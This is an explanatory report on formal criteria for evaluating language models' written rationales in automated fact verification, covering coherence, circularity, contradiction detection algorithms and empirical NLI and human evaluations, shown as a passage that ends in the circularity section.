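# Coherence, non-circularity, relevance and non-redundancy as tests of a language model's written rationales

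## Rationales, propositions and links

A rationale is a short text that a language model writes as the reason for one of its answers. Coherence, non-circularity, relevance and non-redundancy are criteria for judging rationales. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) formally defines each criterion, using fact verification as the example task. The criteria concern the form of a rationale, meaning which statements it contains, whether they clash, and how they connect to the answer. They do not test whether the rationale is a true account of how the model reached the answer, which is harder to judge.

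### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. We denote the classifier by m, the text by X and the label by ŷ. The hat marks a predicted value, which may be wrong. In fact verification, X is a claim with some evidence about it, and ŷ is a verdict.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) works through an example from FEVER, a dataset of about 185,000 claims from Wikipedia. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. According to the evidence, the riots took place in Los Angeles County, which is the most populous, so the correct label is "supported". FEVER has two other labels, one for claims that the evidence refutes and one for claims that it is insufficient to settle. Other datasets have finer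 scales. LIAR, which contains 12,800 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, uses six degrees of truthfulness, according to Kotonya and Toni's survey *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (2020).

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, often prefer "supported" to "true" because many systems assume their evidence is correct. The verdict then describes only how the claim relates to the evidence supplied, so it can be wrong if the evidence is wrong. A complete fact-checking system also has to select claims worth checking and search for evidence. The criteria apply only to the last stage, where the system already has the claim and evidence and must produce a verdict and a reason for it.

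A verdict without a reason gives the reader nothing to check and persuades poorly. Guo and colleagues point to research in which calling a claim false often failed to convince people and could harden their belief in it. In *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era*, Russo (2026) cites findings that people revise a false belief more durably when they learn why it is false than when they only see a label. Professional fact-checkers also want reasons. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents. One of them, a director and journalist in Poland, said that a tool that only sorted claims into true and false would amount to censorship.

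It is less clear how much written reasons help in practice. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which free-text explanations made lay readers better at spotting false information but did not help journalists. Sun reports a user study in which people generally regarded the evidence itself as the most reliable source. Research on producing rationales for verdicts is also fairly new. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues presented their 2020 paper, *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, as the first study of how to generate such rationales automatically.

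### Written reasons and highlighted words

An older way to explain a classifier is to highlight the input words that mattered most to the label. For the Rodney King claim, Sun suggests that these might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A reader can see where to look but has to guess how the words combine. A written rationale can supply the missing step, which is that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, the most populous county in the USA.

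A written rationale can also include information that the input doesn't mention. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, give an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. In one sentence, a white race dog runs on the track, and in the other, it runs around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the written explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Highlighting parts of the input can't produce that explanation, because neither text contains it.

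In earlier papers, "rationale" often means the words highlighted in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović trace this usage to the "extractive rationales" of Lei and colleagues, which are short selections from the input that suffice for the prediction on their own. Kotonya and Toni cite that work and also expect rationales typically to come from the input, but they want them in natural language. This report uses the word in their sense from here on.

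Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful rationales from plausible ones. A rationale is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. A rationale can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a separate program trained on explanations that people wrote, then attached to a classifier, will produce convincing reasons with no guarantee that they have anything to do with how the classifier works. Human fact-checkers have a mild version of this problem. Several told Warren and colleagues that their research can be chaotic, while the published explanation is linear and leaves out some of the steps they took.

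### Free-form explanations

Kotonya and Toni's Definition 1 covers the simplest kind of rationale, a plain run of statements:

```
P = (p1, p2, ..., pn),   n finite, n ≥ 1

P ⇝f [m(X) = ŷ]   when P includes some elements of X, and ŷ
```

A free-form explanation P is a finite, non-empty sequence of propositions p. P is "a free-form explanation for the prediction ŷ by model m, given input X" if its propositions include both part of the input and the prediction itself. The sequence may also include other material.

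Their example comes from Snopes, a fact-checking site, which in June 2022 examined a viral Facebook post about the life and death of the mathematician Alan Turing. The claim is that the post is truthful, and the verdict is "Mostly True". Kotonya and Toni divide the explanation into three propositions, in substance these:

- p1: the post got most of the facts right.
- p2: there is no evidence that Turing inspired the design of Apple's logo.
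- p3: Turing's death in 1954 deserves more examination than the post gave it.

The label "Mostly True" does not appear in the list. Kotonya and Toni allow the prediction to be implicit, so the full sequence is (p1, p2, p3, ŷ), where ŷ is the unstated label.

Definition 1 is very easy to satisfy. "There is a Facebook post about Alan Turing. Mostly True." meets it because it contains a piece of the input and the verdict, though nobody would accept it as a justification. The definition can be this loose because it only determines which texts are candidates, and the criteria then separate the good candidates from the bad.

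It also leaves open what a proposition is. Kotonya and Toni mention words, phrases, model predictions and tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text), and they let whoever designs the explanations choose, provided the choice is made first. If single words qualify, a set of highlighted words plus a label is also a free-form explanation. This is too broad for the criteria, because the word "Turing" cannot contradict the word "Apple", and neither is a reason for anything. So a proposition has to be a complete statement that could be true or false. Splitting a real paragraph into such statements is a separate practical problem.

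### Deductive explanations

In the Turing example, the first proposition supports the post and the other two count against it, which is why the verdict is only "mostly" true. The sequence doesn't show this difference, because it lists all three in the same way. A rationale needs links to record which statement bears on which.

Some fact-checkers already think this way. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees described the summary at the top of an article as a numbered list of arguments that "need to completely justify the last point, that is the conclusion". If they don't, the team goes back to work on the article.

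Definition 2 adds the links:

```
(P, R),   P as before,   R ⊆ P × P

(P, R) ⇝d [m(X) = ŷ]   when (P, R) includes some elements of X, and ŷ
```

P × P is the set of all ordered pairs of propositions, including those that pair a proposition with itself, so three propositions give nine pairs. R contains some of these pairs. If (p, q) is in R, there is a link, or arrow, from p to q. A deductive explanation is therefore a directed graph, which is a set of propositions with arrows between them. The condition about the input and the prediction carries over from Definition 1.

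Definition 2 is weaker than the word "deductive" suggests. It does not require the arrows to be valid deductions, or require any of them to end at the prediction. It even allows R to be empty, in which case any free-form explanation counts as deductive.

Kotonya and Toni illustrate the definition with a claim about daffodils, which they wrote by hand. In shortened form:

```
p1: daffodils are perennials
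      |
      v
p2: perennials live for at least two years
      |
      v
p3: a daffodil can live for more than two years   (the claim)

Verdict: Verified
R = {(p1, p2), (p2, p3)}
```

The prediction is again implicit. Predicting "Verified" is the same as asserting the claim, so p3 can stand in for ŷ at the end of the chain. If the verdict is "Refuted", the rationale has to end with the denial of the claim instead of the claim itself.

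### What a link can mean

Kotonya and Toni leave the meaning of R open, as they do the meaning of a proposition. A link from p to q could mean that p is a reason for q, that p supports q, that p is relevant to q, or that the two have something in common. Links could also record the chronological order of pieces of evidence. Only some of these relations have a direction. Sharing a subject does not, so if p and q share a subject, R should contain both (p, q) and (q, p). One explanation might also contain several kinds of link, a possibility they leave for future work.

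They suggest two readings for the daffodil chain, a line of logical reasoning or a linking of statements by common entities. Neither fits exactly.

Take "is a reason for" first. That daffodils are perennials is no reason to think that perennials live for two years; p2 would be just as true if there were no daffodils. What actually happens is that p1 and p2 together give a reason for p3, which is also how Kotonya and Toni describe the example in their text. On that reading the picture should be

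```
p1 ---> p3 <--- p2
```

with R = {(p1, p3), (p2, p3)}. Shared subjects do no better. The first two statements share perennials and the last two share a life span of two years, but p1 and p3 both mention daffodils, so they deserve a link that the printed R lacks. The chain makes most sense as an order of telling, in which each statement leads on to the next.

The printed chain is still usable as a test case, because the criteria that involve links depend only on which arrows exist, not on whether they are justified. This makes the criteria easy to apply to a drawing, but whoever draws the arrows has already made some of the judgement. Unless otherwise specified, (p, q) means "p is a reason for q".

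Existing datasets and systems differ considerably here. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe WorldTree, a collection of explanations for elementary-school science questions. Each explanation has about six facts, and WorldTree's makers can build a graph by linking words that the question, answer and facts share. *VeriCoT* (2025), a stricter system, translates each step of a model's reasoning into a logical formula and uses a solver to test whether the formula follows from earlier steps and from premises in the source text. In its worked example, a step stating that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023 passes. "At most 15" would be inconsistent, and a step that relied on a rule missing from the source would be ungrounded. By that standard, neither arrow in the daffodil chain holds alone. Even p1 and p2 together fall slightly short, since a minimum of two years does not strictly imply that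 any daffodil can live for more than two.

VeriCoT works on chain-of-thought output, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer. Kotonya and Toni count such output as a deductive explanation, so their criteria cover model reasoning on any subject. Chain-of-thought text is normally an ordered series of sentences with no list of links, so an evaluator has to supply R, either by assuming that each sentence leads to the next or by working out which earlier sentences each step relies on. These two methods can give different graphs for the same text.

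The framework has a third class, argumentative explanations, whose units are whole arguments that can attack or support one another, as in a debate.

### The 2024 framework

The work is a position paper that grew out of Kotonya's doctoral thesis at Imperial College London. Kotonya and Toni presented it at the LREC-COLING conference in Turin in May 2024. It contains definitions, numerical scores based on some of them, and a link to code that computes the scores. Kotonya and Toni state that they present no empirical results, and they invite others to try the scores on a range of tasks.

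A 2020 survey by the same researchers compared ten explainable fact-checking systems against eight desirable properties, seven of them borrowed from a general list for machine learning. Explanations should, among other things, be free of bias, keep redundant text to a minimum and reflect what was known when someone made the claim. These properties are sensible, but it is hard to say exactly when an explanation has them. The 2024 definitions are far more precise but cover less.

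Warren and colleagues object that the eight properties reflect what developers imagine a good explanation to be and are not grounded in users' needs. The objection also applies to the newer criteria. Kotonya and Toni appeal to research on how people explain things to each other, but they did not ask any fact-checkers whether a non-circular or non-redundant rationale is more useful.

Coherence, which the researchers adapted from their earlier work on summaries, applies to both free-form and deductive explanations, while the other criteria apply only to deductive ones.

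- Coherence: no group of propositions in the rationale is contradictory.
- Non-circularity: following the arrows never leads from a proposition back to itself.
- Strong relevance: every proposition has an arrow straight to the prediction.
- Weak relevance: every proposition reaches the prediction by some path of arrows.
- Non-redundancy: remove any one proposition, and what remains no longer justifies the prediction.

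## Coherence and the detection of contradictions

Kotonya and Toni define coherence in a single line, their Definition 5:

```
P satisfies coherence   when   no subset of P is contradictory
```

A set of propositions is contradictory if its members cannot all be true together. The conflict may be within one sentence, between two, or among several that are inconsistent only as a group. A rationale made entirely of false statements is still coherent if those statements are consistent with each other.

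The definition grew out of three older properties. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, divided a rationale into sentences e1, ..., en and tested them against the claim C and against each other:

```
Strong global coherence:   every ei entails C
Weak global coherence:     no ei entails not-C
Local coherence:           no ei entails not-ej, for any i and j
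```

One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Local coherence is Definition 5 restricted to pairs of sentences, because a sentence entails the negation of another exactly when the two cannot both be true. The global properties concern the claim, which Definition 5 does not mention. The verdict is one of the propositions, however, so a sentence that conflicts with it makes the whole set contradictory.

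A rationale can have strong global coherence without local coherence. Suppose the claim is that a train arrives before noon, and the rationale reads "It arrives at 8 a.m. It arrives at 9 a.m." Each sentence entails the claim, so both global properties hold, but the two sentences contradict each other.

### Pairs are not enough

A rationale can also pass local coherence and still contradict itself. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give an example about another train, in substance:

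- a: the train arrives at 8 or at 9.
- b: it doesn't arrive at 8.
- c: it doesn't arrive at 9.

If the train arrives at 9, a and b are both true. If it arrives at 8, a and c are. If it arrives at 10, b and c are. No arrival time makes all three true.

This is not a quirk of the word "or". He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for any N of 3 or more there is a set of N(N−1)/2 statements in which every pair is consistent and the whole is not. For N = 3, take three quantities that can each be 0 or 1:

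```
A ≠ B,    B ≠ C,    C ≠ A
```

If A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, any two of the statements A ≠ B, B ≠ C and A ≠ C can be true together. For example, the values A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 satisfy the first two. But all three can't be true, because if A and C both differ from B, they must equal each other. It is also contradictory, for the same reason, to say that Ana, Ben and Carla each work either the day shift or the night shift and that no two of them work the same one.

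The general proof uses N things, N−1 labels, and, for each pair of things, the statement that their labels differ. Two labels are enough to satisfy any two of these statements, but satisfying all of them would take N labels, one more than there are.

The construction shows a more serious problem than the theorem does, because it means that testing sentences in groups of any fixed size can miss a contradiction. With N = 4 there are six statements and three labels. Removing any one statement, such as "A and B differ", makes the other five satisfiable, because A and B can then share a label while C and D take the other two. A checker that tested every group of up to five sentences would therefore pass the contradictory set of six. Larger N gives larger conflicts, which defeat checkers that test larger groups.

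None of the studies below measured how often conflicts of this kind occur in real rationales, and such conflicts may be rare. Still, a test that checks only pairs cannot show that a rationale satisfies Definition 5.

### Finding the conflict

"No subset is contradictory" looks like an instruction to check every subset, and ten propositions have 1,023 of them even without the empty one. One check is enough. Adding sentences to a contradictory group never makes it consistent, a property that He and colleagues call monotonicity, so if any subset of P is contradictory then P is too. P also counts as a subset of itself. Definition 5 therefore comes to this:

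```
P satisfies coherence   when   all the propositions in P can be true together
```

Subsets matter only when the rationale is inconsistent and someone wants to know which sentences cause the contradiction. The relevant subset is a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), a contradictory group of sentences that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. In the train example, the MUS is all three sentences. An added sentence about the station having a café would belong to no MUS. A long rationale can contain several MUSes, and they can overlap.

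QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, finds one MUS by repeated halving. It needs a judge that can answer "consistent" or "inconsistent" about any group of sentences. At each stage it searches a set S for members of the conflict while holding a background set B fixed:

1. If B is already inconsistent, or if B and S together are consistent, return nothing.
2. If S has only one member, return it.
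3. Otherwise split S into halves S1 and S2.
4. Search S1 with B and all of S2 as background. Call the result D1.
5. Search S2 with B and D1 as background. Call the result D2.
6. Return D1 and D2 together.

Suppose the algorithm receives the train sentences a, b and c and the café sentence d in the order a, d, b, c. It splits them into {a, d} and {b, c}, then searches {a, d} by splitting it again while holding b and c fixed. The other three sentences are consistent without a but inconsistent with it, so a belongs to the conflict. The algorithm then drops d because the background {b, c, a} is already inconsistent. Next it searches {b, c} with only a fixed. Both b and c belong to the conflict, because a is consistent with either one alone but not with both together. The algorithm therefore returns {a, b, c}.

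The algorithm cleverly keeps S2 in the background while it searches S1. Testing the halves separately would have revealed nothing wrong with either, because the conflict spans both.

With a reliable judge, the number of questions grows roughly as k log n, where k is the size of the conflict and n is the number of sentences. Comparing all pairs takes 435 checks for 30 sentences and 4,950 for 100, and can still miss a conflict that arises only among three or more sentences. For a rationale of four sentences, the difference hardly matters. The bigger practical problem is that a language model acting as judge may call a group inconsistent and then call a larger group containing it consistent. This violates monotonicity, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

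### Refuted claims, mixed verdicts and quotations

A rationale for a refuted claim should contradict the claim, but the 2020 properties don't allow for this. PUBHEALTH, Kotonya and Toni's dataset of 11,832 health claims, includes a false claim that under Obamacare, Medicare covers patients aged 76 and over only if their primary care physician admits them to hospital. The journalist's explanation denies this almost word for word, so it fails weak global coherence as printed.

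To fix this, Kotonya and Toni counted a contradiction as neutral whenever the claim's label is "false". The journalist's explanation now passes, but so does any other explanation of a false claim. The fix also does not correct the opposite error.

*Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an explanation that fails in this way. The false claim was that the Obama administration shut down the Amber Alert programme, which broadcasts news of abducted children, because of a government shutdown. Zarharan and colleagues told Vicuna-13B, a small language model they had fine-tuned on PUBHEALTH, that the claim was false and asked for an explanation. Vicuna's one-sentence explanation repeated the claim. It satisfies strong global, weak global and local coherence, even though it argues for the wrong verdict.

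Definition 5 gets both cases right if the evaluator writes out the verdict "refuted" as a full statement, "the claim is false." Vicuna's sentence contradicts its verdict, so the rationale is incoherent, while the Obamacare denial agrees with its verdict. A rationale has to include part of the input, and the claim counts as input. But an evaluator who lists a refuted claim among the propositions, as if the rationale asserted it, will find every correct refutation contradictory. The part of the input that goes into P should therefore be evidence, or a report that somebody made the claim.

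"Mixture" verdicts are harder to test for coherence. One PUBHEALTH claim is that expired boxes of cake and pancake mix are dangerously toxic. According to the explanation, mouldy mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but mix that is merely past its date is not inherently dangerous to ordinarily healthy people. These statements are compatible, since expired mix need not be mouldy, but the second contradicts the claim. Because the label isn't "false", the 2020 remedy doesn't apply, and the rationale fails weak global coherence. Under Definition 5, the rationale is coherent if "mixture" means that the claim is partly true and partly false, but not if a checker takes it to mean that the claim is true. "Mostly True" in the Turing example has the same problem, so labels between true and false need written definitions before anyone can test coherence with them.

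Software can also misread the pancake explanation, which puts a true correction under the heading "What's false". A program that takes the heading literally will treat the correction as false.

When a text is split into propositions, each proposition has to keep its attributions, dates and conditions. Otherwise, a coherent rationale can become contradictory. In explaining the Amber Alert claim, the journalist first reports that people on Twitter and some bloggers said the administration had shut the system down, then explains that the system kept sending out alerts. These statements are consistent, but shortening the first from "people said that the administration shut it down" to "the administration shut it down" would make it contradict the second.

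### Why strong global coherence rejects good reasoning

Strong global coherence would be a bad test even if every claim were true, because it requires each sentence to entail the claim on its own. Premises normally support a claim only together, as the two in the daffodil example do. A rationale also fails the test if it includes an intermediate step or a sentence of background.

Text passes only if every sentence settles by itself whether the claim is true. In practice, such sentences often restate the claim, which is itself a fault. Kotonya and Toni's example of an explanation that meets all three properties addresses the claim that a list of chemicals accurately depicts the composition of a banana. The explanation is one long sentence that begins by saying the graphic accurately depicts the chemicals in a banana.

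A better requirement is that the sentences together entail the claim, or its denial if the verdict is "refuted". But that is logical sufficiency, which is a different property from coherence. The preference for direct support over chains also appears in strong relevance.

### The printed score

Kotonya and Toni also turn Definition 5 into a number:

```
Coh(E) = (1/N') × Σ [not contr(P', ŷ)] × [not contr(P', X)]

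summed over the subsets P' of P;   N' = number of subsets of P
```

Here contr is 1 if its two arguments contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The paper introduces Coh as a measure of how far a rationale violates coherence, but Coh rises as conflicts disappear, so 1 is the best score. The formula compares each subset with the prediction and with the input. It never compares the propositions in a subset with one another, which is odd because Definition 5 concerns only that comparison.

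Coh can still detect an internal contradiction, depending on how one interprets contr. Under classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, including the denial of the prediction ŷ, so a contradictory subset contradicts ŷ and the score falls. An evaluator who compares sentences with ŷ and X one at a time will get a different result, and an NLI model might give either result.

Suppose the claim is that a train arrives before noon, and the evidence is a timetable that lists a morning arrival. The rationale consists of "it arrives at 8", "it arrives at 9" and the verdict, "it arrives before noon". These three propositions have eight subsets. On the logical reading, the two subsets that contain both times are contradictory, so Coh = 6/8 = 0.75. On the sentence-by-sentence reading, nothing conflicts with the verdict or the timetable, so Coh = 1 and the contradiction goes undetected.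 If the timetable gives the arrival time as 8, the four subsets that contain "it arrives at 9" conflict with it, and both readings give 0.5. Without the logical reading, Coh detects a contradiction between sentences only when the verdict or the input contradicts one of them.

The score doesn't work for refuted claims. In fact verification, X contains both the claim and the evidence, so if the evidence refutes the claim, X is contradictory before the rationale is added. On the logical reading, every subset then conflicts with X, and even a flawless refutation scores 0. The other reading is little better. Suppose the timetable puts the arrival at 8 p.m. and the rationale is "it arrives at 8 p.m., so it doesn't arrive before noon". Both propositions contradict the claim, so only the empty subset, one of four, is compatible with X, and Coh = 1/4.

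The averaging is also strange. On the logical reading, a single conflict among k propositions makes one in every 2^k subsets inconsistent. A contradiction between two sentences therefore lowers the score to 0.75 however long the rationale is, while one spread over three sentences lowers it only to 0.875. There is no reason for the second penalty to be half the first. Scoring a rationale with 20 propositions also requires checking more than a million subsets.

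The simplest correction is to replace the average with a score of 1 if all the propositions, with the verdict written out in full, can be true together, and 0 if they cannot. Agreement with the evidence should be checked separately, with the claim left out of X. Anyone who needs a graded score could divide the size of the largest consistent subset of P by the size of P. The three train sentences would then score 2/3, and Vicuna's explanation, with its verdict included, would score 1/2. A long rationale with one contradiction would still score close to 1, so the graded score should accompany the yes-or-no score.

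### Early measurements with NLI models

Kotonya and Toni measured the three older properties in 2020, using both people and NLI models. They had explanations from three sources: the journalists, a summarising model that they had fine-tuned on fact-checks and news outside health, and a similar model fine-tuned on PUBHEALTH. Five annotators judged the explanations for 25 claims. Three NLI models judged the whole test set of 1,183. Two of these had learned from SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, and one from MNLI, a more varied collection. The percentages of explanations that satisfied each property were:

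| Property | Judge | Journalists | General model | Health model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global | Annotators | 76.8 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| | Decomposable attention, SNLI | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| | RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | RoBERTa, MNLI | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Weak global | Annotators | 98.4 | 88.8 | 76.8 |
| | Decomposable attention, SNLI | 87.6 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| | RoBERTa, SNLI | 75.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
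| | RoBERTa, MNLI | 87.5 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| Local | Annotators | 65.6 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| | Decomposable attention, SNLI | 55.2 | 51.3 | 64.6 |
| | RoBERTa, SNLI | 52.1 | 48.0 | 60.1 |
| | RoBERTa, MNLI | 54.8 | 50.2 | 62.4 |

The wide gap in strong global coherence is probably due largely to differences between the question readers answered and the test applied with the NLI models. A sample from the questionnaire asks which label the reader would give the claim "taking into account the entire explanation". The NLI test required every sentence to entail the claim. For the reasons above, few good explanations can meet that requirement.

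Kotonya and Toni concluded that NLI is a reliable approximation for weak global and local coherence, but said a larger human study would have to confirm this. The NLI scores are fairly close to the annotators' scores, but the rankings are not. On local coherence, the annotators ranked the journalists first, while all three NLI models ranked the health model first. On weak global coherence, the annotators saw a gap of more than 20 points between the journalists and the health model. One NLI model ranked the three sources in the same order as the annotators, but with a gap of 3.5 points, and another ranked them in reverse order. Someone using these NLI scores to choose between explanation systems could easily have picked the wrong one.

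The human scores are also unreliable. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether any sentences contradict each other, the annotators agreed 62% of the time about the journalists' explanations and 53% of the time about the general model's. Random answers would agree 50% of the time. With 25 claims, it isn't clear that the human ranking would hold if the study were repeated.

Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RU22Fact*, ran a similar evaluation on claims about the Russia–Ukraine war, with 100 samples, five annotators and two NLI models. This time RoBERTa came close to the annotators on local coherence, finding 90.0% of the reference explanations locally coherent against their 93.4%. On all three properties, RoBERTa and the annotators both ranked the reference explanations first and GPT-3.5's second. BERT, an older model trained on the same MNLI data, found only 60.4% of the reference explanations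 locally coherent. For strong global coherence, RoBERTa's figure was again far from the annotators', at 24.1% against 58.2%. So an NLI model can track human judgements of coherence, but this has to be checked for the particular model and texts.

### Language models as explainers

Zarharan and colleagues applied the same properties to explanations by seven language models, including GPT-4, Llama-70B and Vicuna-13B. They prompted the models with and without worked examples and fine-tuned two of the smaller ones. The models had to explain a correct label they were given in one task, and both predict and explain the label in the other. The code for the 2020 measurements was not public, so they rebuilt the measurements from the description.

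The four NLI models gave very different results. For one set of GPT-3.5 explanations, local coherence ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the NLI model. Part of the problem is that this measure favours short explanations, because longer ones contain many more sentence pairs that could be wrongly flagged as contradictory. Five sentences make ten pairs, and ten sentences make 45. If an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of pairs, independently of one another, about 82% of consistent five-sentence explanations will pass, but only 40% of consistent ten-sentence ones.

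For the human evaluation, five annotators spent around 250 hours on 520 explanations, 52 from each of ten combinations of model, prompt and task. Three of their seven criteria concern content: the explanation should add nothing from outside the source, leave out nothing important, and let the reader recover the right label. Two concern consistency, internally and with the source, and two concern repetition. For the task in which the label was supplied, the table compares some of these results with the strongest NLI model's scores, all in percentages.

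| Explainer | Strong global (NLI) | Local (NLI) | Met the three content criteria (human) | Met all seven (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 1.4 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 36.5 |
| Llama-70B, no examples | 4.0 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 15.3 | 82.6 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama-70B, with examples | 30.4 | 81.1 | 32.7 | 25.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned | 30.5 | 75.6 | 36.5 | 25.0 |

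Strong global coherence ranks the explainers in almost exactly the opposite order to the content ratings. The explainers whose texts gave readers what they needed scored close to zero on coherence, and those that scored 30% did worst with readers. The comparison has only five rows, and the pattern disappears once repetition is counted, but it would be expected of a property that favours restating the claim. Zarharan and colleagues report consistently weak correlations between the automatic scores and human ratings.

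Actual contradictions seem to have been uncommon. Adding the two consistency criteria to the three on content disqualified at most two of 52 explanations in any of the ten combinations, and none in seven of them. The strongest NLI model flagged internal conflicts in 38% of the explanations Llama-70B wrote without being shown examples. The comparison isn't exact, since the human figure leaves out explanations that had already failed on content, but many of those flags were probably false alarms.

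Only 25% of the journalists' explanations met the content criteria, and 19% met all seven. Kotonya and Toni had collected them automatically, and for Associated Press and Reuters stories the "explanation" is the opening paragraph. In one entry, the claim is that a supplement called InteliGEN can boost brain function, but the explanation describes holidaymakers fleeing bushfires in Australia. The explanation doesn't contradict itself or the claim, so it satisfies local and weak global coherence even though it is irrelevant.

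### Checking whole sets

These measurements date from when NLI models compared sentences in pairs. Newer methods give a model the whole set of statements at once. Song and colleagues trained a small language model, SC-Energy, to read a set of statements and return one number, the energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. Each training example pairs a consistent set with an inconsistent one, often differing in a single statement, and the loss penalizes the model unless the inconsistent set's energy is higher by at least a fixed margin. Sets with energy above a threshold are then classified as inconsistent.

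They built two datasets. Set-LConVQA consists of questions with answers, such as whether a desk is brown, and each of its conflicts contains a clashing pair. Set-SNLI consists of sentences built from logical rules, and some of its conflicts need three sentences. The scores are macro-F1, which balances performance on consistent and inconsistent sets and has a maximum of 1:

| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
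|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| SC-Energy, trained on both datasets | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| SC-Energy, trained only on the other dataset | 0.508 | 0.432 |

Checking a whole set of statements together works much better than comparing them in pairs, even on Set-LConVQA, where pairwise comparison can in principle find every conflict. The pairwise method does worse there mostly because of false alarms, since a single pair wrongly judged contradictory causes the whole set to be labelled inconsistent. An ordinary classifier given whole sets detected inconsistency about as well as SC-Energy, so most of the gain comes from processing the statements together rather than from the energy function. SC-Energy was better at locating the faulty statements, identifying exactly the right ones in 92% of cases, against 78% for the classifier and 73%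 for GPT-4o.

The bottom row of the table shows that almost nothing SC-Energy learned on one dataset carried over to the other, since a model that called every set inconsistent would score 0.416. With one or two hundred examples from the new dataset, SC-Energy did somewhat better. Answers from a real language model were also much harder to classify than constructed sets. When Song and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers to related questions, about half the sets were inconsistent. SC-Energy classified 69% of the sets correctly, compared with 60% when GPT-4o checked its own answers.

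He and colleagues organise the judge's work rather than training the judge. Their method, QXR, asks a language model whether a set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, QuickXplain finds a MUS, the method deletes a claim from it, and the process repeats until the model finds no conflict. The aim is to keep as many claims as possible. For comparison, they also asked the same models to pick the largest consistent subset in one go.

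The experiments tested seven models on sets of around 30 claims made from FEVER and from VitaminC, a dataset in which small edits to Wikipedia reverse what the evidence supports. When asked directly, the models tended to discard too many valid claims. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the valid claims when asked directly and 96% with QXR, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% and 97%. QXR had the higher F1 with every model on VitaminC and with six of the seven on FEVER. The exception was Opus 4.6, which scored 0.989 on FEVER when asked directly and 0.964 with QXR. When a model can already handle the whole set, the extra questions only add opportunities for error.

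He and colleagues planted only pairwise conflicts in the VitaminC sets, so the experiment doesn't test the three-way conflicts that their theorem is about. Set-SNLI, where GPT-4o scored 0.710, is better evidence on those. Thirty claims are also many more than most rationales contain. For a rationale of five or six sentences, a capable model can check the whole text for consistency in one query, and QuickXplain can be run if the answer is "inconsistent".

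## Circular explanations and explanations that restate the answer

A rationale can be perfectly consistent and still go round in a circle. "The inspector is reliable because her report was right, and her report was right because she is reliable" contains no contradiction, but it gives nothing to a reader who doubts the inspector. Kotonya and Toni rule out such explanations in their Definition 6:

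```
(P, R) is non-circular   when there is no proposition p in P,
and no p'1, ..., p'k in P, such that

(p'1, p'2), (p'2, p'3), ..., (p'k-1, p'k) are all in R
and   p'1 = p'k = p
```

In graph terms, R has no directed cycle, meaning no path of arrows that ends where it began.

### Checking for a cycle

Suppose the claim is that lorries can safely cross a certain bridge, and the verdict is "supported". The rationale has five propositions:

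- p1: the inspector reported no cracks in the bridge.
- p2: the inspector's reports are reliable.
- p3: the bridge has no cracks.
- p4: engineers designed the bridge for lorries.
- p5: lorries can safely cross the bridge (the claim).

```
p1 ---> p3 ---> p5 <--- p4
        ^
        |
        p2

R = {(p1, p3), (p2, p3), (p3, p5), (p4, p5)}
```

Topological sorting is a standard way to put the nodes of a graph in an order in which every arrow points forward. Such an order exists only if the graph has no cycle, so the attempt to find one doubles as a test:

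1. Count the arrows arriving at each proposition.
2. Remove a proposition that has none, along with the arrows leaving it, and update the counts.
3. Repeat until no such proposition is left.

For the bridge, the counts change as follows:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove p1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove p2 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove p3 | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |
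| Remove p4 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The procedure then removes p5 too, so the rationale is non-circular. If we add the sentence "We know that the inspector's reports are reliable because this one was right about the cracks," we add an arrow from p3 to p2. The procedure can still remove p1 and p4, but it then stops because p2, p3 and p5 each have one incoming arrow. We can find the circle by following the arrows backwards from any remaining proposition until we reach one twice. Starting at p5, we go to p3, then to p2 and back to p3. The claim, p5, isn't on the circle and remains only because it depends on p3.

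The time needed to check for circularity is proportional to the number of propositions and links, so a computer can check even a very long rationale in almost no time. Unlike the test for coherence, this check requires no judgment about meaning once the links are in place.

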